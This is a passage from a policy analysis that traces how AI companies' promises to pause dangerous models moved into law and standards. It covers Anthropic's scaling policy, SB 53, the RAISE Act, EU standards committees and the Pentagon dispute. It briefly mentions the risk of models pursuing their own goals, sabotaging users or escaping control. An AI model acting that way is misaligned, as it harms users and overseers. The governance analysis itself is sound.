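| Exit agreements | How many leavers had signed, if they dared to answer | An oversight, according to leaders; pressure, according to leavers | Almost nothing before the leak | Terms, deadlines and signatures |
| 2025 framework revision | Whether staff said they still ran the tests | Possibly the drafters' reasons | The narrower duty | Whether OpenAI had run the tests |
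| Murati's testimony | Very little, since few people knew | Her account of two conflicting statements | That a safety board existed | Possibly the lawyers' actual advice |
| GPT-4 test in India | Perhaps that some staff had heard of it | That the test went ahead without approval | That review was supposed to come before release | A deployment with no matching approval |

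## One commitment followed from company policy into law

Document tracing should work best on a commitment that many organisations have rewritten in public, as OpenAI did with its framework. One such commitment requires a company to publish in advance a level of danger, and then not to develop or release a model that reaches it. Between 2023 and 2026, American legislators wrote the requirement to publish into law but mostly left out the requirement to stop, while the EU kept a version of both.

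### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company sorted models into AI safety levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of the tasks chosen to test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for the relevant level.

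The policy also required staff to test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods. If a model triggered a warning before the next level's security measures were ready, staff had to pause training and investigate. If they decided the test had been too cautious, they had to write new tests and update the policy before resuming. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

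The Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter. The policy did not assign anyone outside the company to check compliance, and it set no penalty for violations. Anthropic still called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government.

The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

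In the May 2025 edition, Anthropic still described the policy in the same words, as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it made the commitment easier to keep. According to Anthropic's version history, that edition removed more kinds of insider from the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop. Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in the same month.

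### Sixteen companies in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is available in several places, including AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain how they chose them. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

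Unlike Anthropic's policy, this promise had no exception for reckless competitors. However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. A company could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why. The only firm deadline was for publishing a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments named no inspector or penalty.

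Many companies kept the publishing part of the promise without either. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. But GovAI counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had none a year after the deadline, including Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 27 nations made a similar commitment to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The closing statement of the Paris summit contained no such thresholds, so this commitment appears to have stalled, though officials may have continued the work in private.

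Two other leading companies had published frameworks by the Seoul summit. OpenAI's first edition, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 edition provides only for a temporary halt. Google DeepMind published its first framework a few days before the summit. Its February 2025 edition allows the company to put a dangerous model on hold but does not require it to, so carrying on would not be a breach.

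### A duty to stop in the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is the best evidence against the idea that the duty to stop disappears when a commitment moves into law. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories set criteria in advance for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. They "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if they have judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and then reassess the risks.

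Each signatory writes its own criteria, but it must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Officials can therefore read the company's reasoning and challenge it, a right nobody had under Anthropic's policy or the Seoul commitments.

The AI Act applies whether or not a company has signed, so it covers Meta, which refused to. Under the Act, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. They come closest, of anything in these texts, to letting an outsider stop a release, but no one can know how well they work until the Commission uses them.

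Much of the code resembles what companies had already written. In a 2025 paper, separate from the study that scored twelve frameworks, Lily Stelling and several co-authors compared the code's third draft with company documents. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, though they did not present these passages as evidence of legal compliance.

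### What California enacted

California's legislature had already tried to impose a direct duty to stop. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a provision that critics called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's successor as much narrower and "very light-touch".

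That successor became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, responds to the risks it finds, and reviews those risks when deciding whether to release a model. The law requires this review, but a company could review every model and still release them all.

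The law indirectly requires a company to stop when its framework requires it, because the company must "comply with" that framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model that fails a certain test, and the company releases one anyway, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the company promised only to consider holding the model back, the Attorney General has little to enforce. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline, committing the company to publish changes by the day they take effect.

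Two documents can use the same words for very different amounts of harm. In 2023, Anthropic used "catastrophic" for events causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 covers a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The statute is weaker on stopping than the policy, but it covers smaller disasters.

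Legislators amended the bill to remove its main provision for checking compliance, an independent audit every year from 2030, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A company can no longer use a contract to stop them reporting a violation to the Attorney General, as an exit agreement like OpenAI's might have done.

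Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to convert voluntary commitments into public accountability. That is a fair description of the law's publishing requirements, but a company's promise to stop has legal force in California only if the company puts it in its framework and keeps it there.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, five months after California passed its law, Anthropic rewrote its policy to say that it "cannot commit" to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry. It no longer promised to stop whenever its own safeguards were inadequate.

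Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic also reported that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished.

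The company added that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". GovAI also mentions the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

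A conditional version of the promise remains in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. An outsider would have even less, so a breach would be much harder to prove than a breach of the 2023 promise.

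Anthropic also added a duty to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve the report. A third party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year, but not the outcomes. In April, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which created no duty because any company is free to do that.

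Some critics accepted the decision but thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them would make future cooperation harder. He still preferred an open revision to a silent breach. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, said he had never had faith in the policy.

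The dispute is partly about what the promise had been. Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member using the same image to explain why the company wanted more flexibility. The written policy had always allowed revisions and exceptions, so a tracer who read only the text might have concluded that little had changed, and missed that some of the promise's force came from what staff told people about it. Habryka's account is one person's memory of private conversations, but Mowshowitz also quotes a written comment in which an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

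GovAI's two analysts were unhappy with the revision at first but became more positive, because they preferred honesty about constraints to commitments Anthropic would not keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. But they worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without publishing more about their risks. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation to solve it.

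Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later, the revised policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the requirement. Anthropic had already published a report on the danger that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, so the timing doesn't show that the company was avoiding the work.

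### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York nearly enacted a direct duty. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

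The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's text contains no ban on deployment. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the final version's main duties as implementing, publishing and following a framework.

The negotiators also cut the maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million, where the earlier text allowed $10 million, and that the limit for later violations is $3 million instead of $30 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. New York's rules may still end up stricter than California's, since the state's Department of Financial Services can add to them.

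Illinois restored the independent audits that California had removed. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own threshold, but would have nothing to report if the company had never promised to stop there.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In December, Reuters reported (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline requires a company to specify a level of danger or to stop if it reaches one.

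The table puts the documents in order. The last column shows whether a company that reaches its own danger level has to stop.

| Document | Who must do what | By when | Main check or penalty | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic policy, 2023 | Anthropic tests its models against set danger levels | Every three months and every fourfold rise in effective compute | Board and trust; no penalty | Yes, except in an extreme emergency |
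| OpenAI framework, 2023 | OpenAI scores each model's risks | Before release or further development | Internal safety group; no penalty | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signatories set thresholds and publish a framework | February 2025 | None | Yes, in extreme cases |
| Google DeepMind framework, 2025 | Google DeepMind plans a response to a dangerous model | When a model reaches an alert threshold | Internal review; no penalty | Optional |
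| EU code, 2025 | Signatories judge whether risks are acceptable | Before going ahead | AI Office; fines under the AI Act | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Large developers publish and follow a framework | From January 2026, with yearly reviews | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Only if the framework contains one |
| Anthropic policy, February 2026 | Anthropic publishes risk reports | Every three to six months | Board, trust and some outside review; no penalty | Only in certain competitive situations |
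| New York RAISE Act, 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework | From January 2027 | Financial regulator; $1 million, then $3 million | Apparently as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Large developers hire an auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Independent auditor | Apparently as in California |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies form safety teams and hire auditors | 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors; voluntary | None in the reported deadlines |

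In the United States, the penalties for breaking a safety promise grew while the promises became weaker. In 2023, a developer could break its promises without legal consequences. By 2026, it could be fined for doing so in California, but Anthropic had withdrawn the best-known promise to pause from its policy. Laws of this kind could weaken promises further, because a company that can be fined only for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for its revision, and the documents do not show that it was one.

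The similarity between the state laws and the companies' frameworks is not accidental. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. It is harder to tell how much the companies influenced the wording.

### The first alleged breach

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning a tier from one to three for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the reports it published with them contained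 no tiers.

The four risks are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU code requires its signatories to assess the same four. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, but California's Attorney General may be able to enforce a promise about it because OpenAI put the European list in the framework it wrote for California. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project.

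OpenAI told Forlini and Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project replied that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI's defence would be stronger if it had published an equivalent assessment under another name. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and assigned a tier, its reports should contain some of this. If it did not, it may have failed to follow its own framework. The company could still argue that its other tests covered the danger, or that it had promised to assign the tiers but not to publish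 them. Only the Attorney General can take the question to court.

Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million in fines. SB 53 requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. These companies may worry more about bad publicity than about the fines.

The same releases tested the promise to stop. Forlini and Nolan report that OpenAI classed Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework, and released it. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because the 2025 edition allows OpenAI to continue once it has good enough safeguards. OpenAI had been rewriting the framework since August, so a tracer would first have to establish which edition applied on the day of release. The tracer would then need to see OpenAI's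 internal assessment of its safeguards.

SB 53 makes some of this evidence harder to get. Companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models and reports of serious incidents. The law exempts both, along with whistleblowers' reports, from California's Public Records Act. Researchers who want the government's copies will instead have to rely on anonymised annual summaries, which begin in 2027. A company that redacts part of a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years, which could help an investigator with legal powers.

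### Carnegie's advice on carrying out the law

Two months after the allegation, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk, and government bodies get the power to verify what the companies report. Ziosi and colleagues think this makes sense because AI changes too quickly for legislators to be confident of choosing the right rules in advance. On this view, it is reasonable for a first law not to include a general duty to stop, because its purpose is to produce evidence for later laws.

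The verifying half is less developed. The report lists basic questions that California still has to settle, including how detailed a company's framework should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The first question matters for the promise to stop, because if the state accepts a framework that describes its thresholds in general terms, the Attorney General will struggle to show that a company has crossed one. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

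The report's list of authors is also useful for document tracing. Sophie Williams, one of the authors, co-wrote GovAI's analysis of Anthropic's revision, so the two publications are not fully independent assessments. Another author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI. A third author, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential reports. Some of the report's advice may therefore reach the state through a colleague and leave no citation to trace.

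## How commitments stall in standards committees and purchase contracts

Legislators publish their bills and amendments, so anyone could follow how California and New York rewrote the promise to stop. Standards committees and purchasing offices also turn general commitments into detailed duties, but they keep much of their paperwork private. If one of them takes up a commitment and publishes nothing, a researcher has to find out whether people are still drafting, somebody refused, or the work is going well in private.

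### From a legal requirement to a harmonised standard

The EU's AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, a company that sells a high-risk system has to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't define one. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the practical detail through their joint committee, JTC 21. A requirement becomes a harmonised standard in six steps:

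1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request with a list of subjects and a deadline. It made its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and amended it in 2025.
2. CEN and CENELEC accept the request, and JTC 21 divides the subjects among its working groups. Experts join through a national standards body, such as France's AFNOR, and work on a draft until most agree and nobody strongly objects.
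3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text, and some countries' votes count for more than others'.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request and the Act.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the law presume that firms following the standard comply. The European Parliament and member states can still object.

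The Commission usually hires consultants to check finished standards, but it decided to use its own staff for AI standards. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, interpret this as a way of keeping more control.

A requirement can lose force during this process. The fullest inside account of the committee is Gornet and Herman's *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), which Mélanie Gornet also included in her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). One expert they interviewed described ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management. The standard sets no thresholds, so a company that follows it defines its own performance requirements, documents them and shows that it has met them. Frontier safety frameworks work in much the same way.

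Some experts wanted Europe to adopt this standard for the Act's requirement on quality management. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable, partly because its drafters meant risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risk to people. In *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, an expert said companies could have used the international definition to balance profit against human rights. The ruling shows why it matters who does the final check, since many committee members already worked with the international standard.

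The requested standards cover only high-risk systems, although Gornet notes that a later request could add general-purpose models. If a tracer finds nothing in the drafts about testing a model for biological-weapons risks, that is because nobody asked the committee to cover it, not because the committee rejected the idea. Developers' promises about their most capable models went into the EU code of practice instead.

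### A timetable that keeps moving

The Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for high-risk systems were to apply from summer 2026, so companies would have had about a year to prepare. When Gornet and Herman did their interviews in 2024, some experts already considered the April date wishful thinking, and one guessed June 2026 instead.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' technical detail, scope and fit with one another. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced that a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the regular working groups. Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented and argue that, if the Commission pressed for it, the Commission went well beyond its usual role.

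The Commission later said, in a February 2026 reply, that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay. This makes pressure plausible but doesn't show that the Commission asked for this particular measure. It also said that it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act, was considering issuing guidance to fill the gap, and had no plans at that stage to write "common specifications", the official substitute for harmonised standards.

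According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC should publish the first standards in 2026, and the Commission will then start its review. The delay will therefore continue after publication.

People on the committee explain the delay in different ways. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the argument over the international management standard had delayed the work by more than a year. One of Gornet and Herman's interviewees recalled that it took two years to write the two paragraphs proposing a standard on trustworthiness. Others said that IT experts had never written harmonised standards before and didn't know how far they could go beyond the wording of the Act. Some of the delay could therefore have happened even if everyone on the committee had wanted strong rules quickly.

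### Counting the people on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who was writing the rules in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The two organizations don't publish a list of members, and the committee's secretariat didn't answer a request for one, so the group searched LinkedIn and other public pages. It found 143 people who appeared to be involved. It identified 54 as representing companies and 24 as representing consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

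More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. Consultants are harder to classify because they don't have to declare publicly which clients they represent.

Self-reporting may have skewed Corporate Europe Observatory's list towards consultants, although the organisation saw no reason to think it favoured any group. Several of Gornet and Herman's interviewees said that standards work helps consultants find clients, so consultants may be more likely to mention it online. One interviewee complained that people advertised their involvement without ever having taken an active part. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete, and the total number of members is also uncertain. The Commission told the organisation that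 more than 200 experts were involved, whereas Hennessy and Mügge cite a 2025 figure of over 1,000.

Gornet and Herman had a better starting point, because they had joined a working group and could see its list of 218 registered people. The list gave each person's name, email address and national body, and the researchers looked up employers themselves. About three-quarters of the people came from the private sector, but that category included consumer groups, think tanks and standards bodies. Almost a third of the people on the list worked for large multinational companies.

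In March 2025, the committee's inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

| Source of the count | People covered | Result | Main difficulty |
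|---|---|---|---|
| Online search | 143 apparent members | 55% from companies or consultancies | Relies mostly on what people say about themselves |
| Working group's list | 218 people in one group | About 75% private | Counts consumer groups as private |
| Committee questionnaire | Members who answered | More than half from outside industry | Outsiders can't see the results |

These results may be less contradictory than they look. A self-employed consultant might count as "independent" in the questionnaire and as industry in Corporate Europe Observatory's tally. To check, a researcher would need the questionnaire's categories and response rate, but CEN and CENELEC keep the results on a platform for members.

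These counts don't measure influence. An expert told Gornet and Herman that only about fifteen people were active across all the working groups, and that many of the rest had joined to get documents early or keep their employers informed. If that is right, even a complete membership list would be a poor guide to who wrote the standards.

### The request for minutes and employers

In January 2025, the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the committee's members shared its minutes and list of participants among themselves, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication. It also said that several civil society groups were taking part, many more than for other product safety laws (European Commission, 2025).

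On 12 May 2025, the group used the EU's law on access to documents to request the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21 and the agendas and minutes of its Working Group 2. The working group handles risk management, quality management and the procedures for checking compliance.

The Commission replied on 28 August. It said the responsible department "does not receive agendas and minutes directly" and had no documents showing who the experts worked for. The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider but didn't. It had already complained on 16 July to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

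The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for the content standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor these bodies' work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. She asked to inspect the results of the Commission's interim reviews and a list of members with their affiliations.

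In its full reply in February 2026, the Commission explained that it had said it didn't hold the documents because CEN and CENELEC keep them on a platform that requires a login. Five officials in the responsible unit and a few colleagues elsewhere had access to the committee's folders, and officials also attended meetings. The platform showed which national body had appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. So when an institution replies that it doesn't hold a document, its staff may still be able to read it on another organization's system.

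The Commission also argued that it would have to refuse such requests anyway, to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It said the Court's 2024 ruling applied to standards the Commission had already cited, not to drafts or minutes.

By then, the Commission had given several reasons for withholding the records, and a researcher's next step depends on the reason. If the records are withheld to protect personal data, she can ask for the number of people from each employer without their names. If the institution doesn't hold the document, she can look for a national authority that does. If the records are withheld to protect commercial interests, she has to argue that the public interest outweighs them.

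The European Commission answered the European Ombudsman's questions and supplied documents, including some from the standards bodies. In April 2026, the Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about openness remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss this and whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

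The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

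The Ombudsman's suggestions don't oblige the Commission to release anything, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. But the complaint produced a published reply from the Commission that describes who has access to the platform, how officials review drafts and what problems they found, most of which Corporate Europe Observatory had not requested in May. This reply is the most informative document in the case, and a tracer who recorded only that the request had failed would have missed it.

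Some other information about the committee is public, including its website and a dashboard of several dozen projects that its chair published in autumn 2024. ETUC, a European trade union confederation, coordinates the public *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the committee's inclusiveness group reviews it. Its editors warn that it doesn't represent the official position of the bodies it covers. These sources can show that a project exists, but they are unlikely to record who opposed it.

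### What fieldwork added

Gornet and Herman got access by registering with AFNOR. From June 2023, they attended meetings of the working group on foundational and societal questions, which was drafting the main standard on trustworthiness. Between April and October 2024, they interviewed 16 experts from large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities, and promised them anonymity.

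The most useful finding is that consensus, which experts described as broad agreement without sustained opposition, in practice lets a few determined people hold up a proposal. One academic expert recalled presenting a proposal and seeing seven hands go up within ten seconds. The expert said the seven people came from different countries but worked for the same company and had the same team leader.

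The minutes of this meeting could have been misleading on their own. Experts don't have to state their employer in plenary meetings, so the minutes might have recorded the objections only as coming from seven countries. A reader who also had a list of employers could have noticed the connection between the objectors, so the refusal to disclose affiliations is at least as important as the refusal to disclose minutes.

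The story also appears in Corporate Europe Observatory's report, which quotes an anonymous expert who saw people from seven countries raise their hands and then realised they all had the same line manager. The two accounts are so similar that they may come from the same person, so a researcher shouldn't count them as independent evidence. But other interviewees in both studies reported seeing colleagues from one company support each other through different national delegations.

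Interviewees also described ways to delay a standard without voting against it. Someone could spend three hours on one paragraph, object to each new wording and wait for the other experts to give up. A record of that meeting might show only a long and careful discussion. Another expert said that "everything is decided at the coffee break" and that plenary meetings just confirm positions. Freedom-of-information laws help little with conversations nobody writes down.

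The fieldwork also showed that participants had unequal resources for the work. Large companies can pay people to follow standards full time, and some have an executive who coordinates their positions. Academics often had to apply for travel grants, and one admitted to following two online meetings at once on separate computers. The EU does fund some civil society groups, including the trade union confederation, which receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, not only AI.

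One reason to be cautious about the interviews is that most of the accusations against large companies came from people outside them. Experts from those companies said that they contributed practical knowledge and that newcomers caused problems by ignoring established procedures. An academic could see a three-hour discussion as obstruction while a company lawyer saw it as proper drafting. Another reason for caution is that the researchers protected their sources, so readers can't tell which company opposed which clause.

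Hennessy and Mügge had a similar difficulty. Their ten interviews were all off the record, because people would not otherwise speak freely about such a political subject. They heard that Commission officials had intervened when drafts conflicted with the Act, but warned that they had few sources and couldn't easily verify it. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also instructs participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. One participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee."

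Fieldwork explained how a standard could stall much better than document requests did, but it couldn't prove why any particular standard had stalled. To prove that, a researcher would want successive drafts, the comments on them, a record of who employed the commenters, and interviews with people on both sides.

### Limits the Pentagon would not accept

Government buyers can also stop a commitment from going further. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

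Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and the results conflict. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October, the company requested a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

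The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military that depends on a model has good reason to worry if the supplier could change the model's behavior, especially when the two disagree about its use. But a developer that can't influence its model after selling it would find it harder to enforce limits on how the customer uses it, including the limits Anthropic has committed to.

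Anthropic also has a reasonable argument that a supplier may decline to sell for certain purposes, and that the government may then buy from someone else but may not punish the supplier for saying so in public. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic in this way. The appeals court focused on the security risk, which partly explains why the two courts reached such different results. Neither decision settles whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

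Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon won't necessarily accept its limits, because a court can cancel an unlawful designation without requiring the government to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could still choose to keep its commitment, but no contract would require the Pentagon to observe those limits.

This refusal is unusually easy to trace because the parties went to court. If Anthropic had quietly dropped the limits to keep its business, an outsider with a copy of the contract would have found no clause on autonomous weapons or surveillance, and could not have told from it whether the company had ever proposed one.

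### What other buyers ask for

US federal purchasing rules from 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with what sellers owe the government. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to ask for a seller's acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the company forbids, but asking for the policy doesn't commit the agency to following it. An official could file a policy with limits like Anthropic's and still sign a contract that omits those limits.

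The Department of Energy's clause requires suppliers to give notice of some changes to their safety policies, which addresses the worry that they will change their systems. This is much milder than excluding the company, and it leaves a document that a tracer could request. But the notice covers the seller's changes, so it provides no evidence of how officials use the system.

Cities have less bargaining power than the Pentagon, and some have dealt with this by asking vendors for the same information. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José helped to start, offers a fact sheet on which vendors describe such things as a system's purpose, training data and performance. (The Coalition is separate from the research organisation GovAI.) If several cities use the sheet, a researcher can compare the answers a vendor gives them. However, a completed sheet doesn't commit the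 vendor to anything unless the contract makes it binding.

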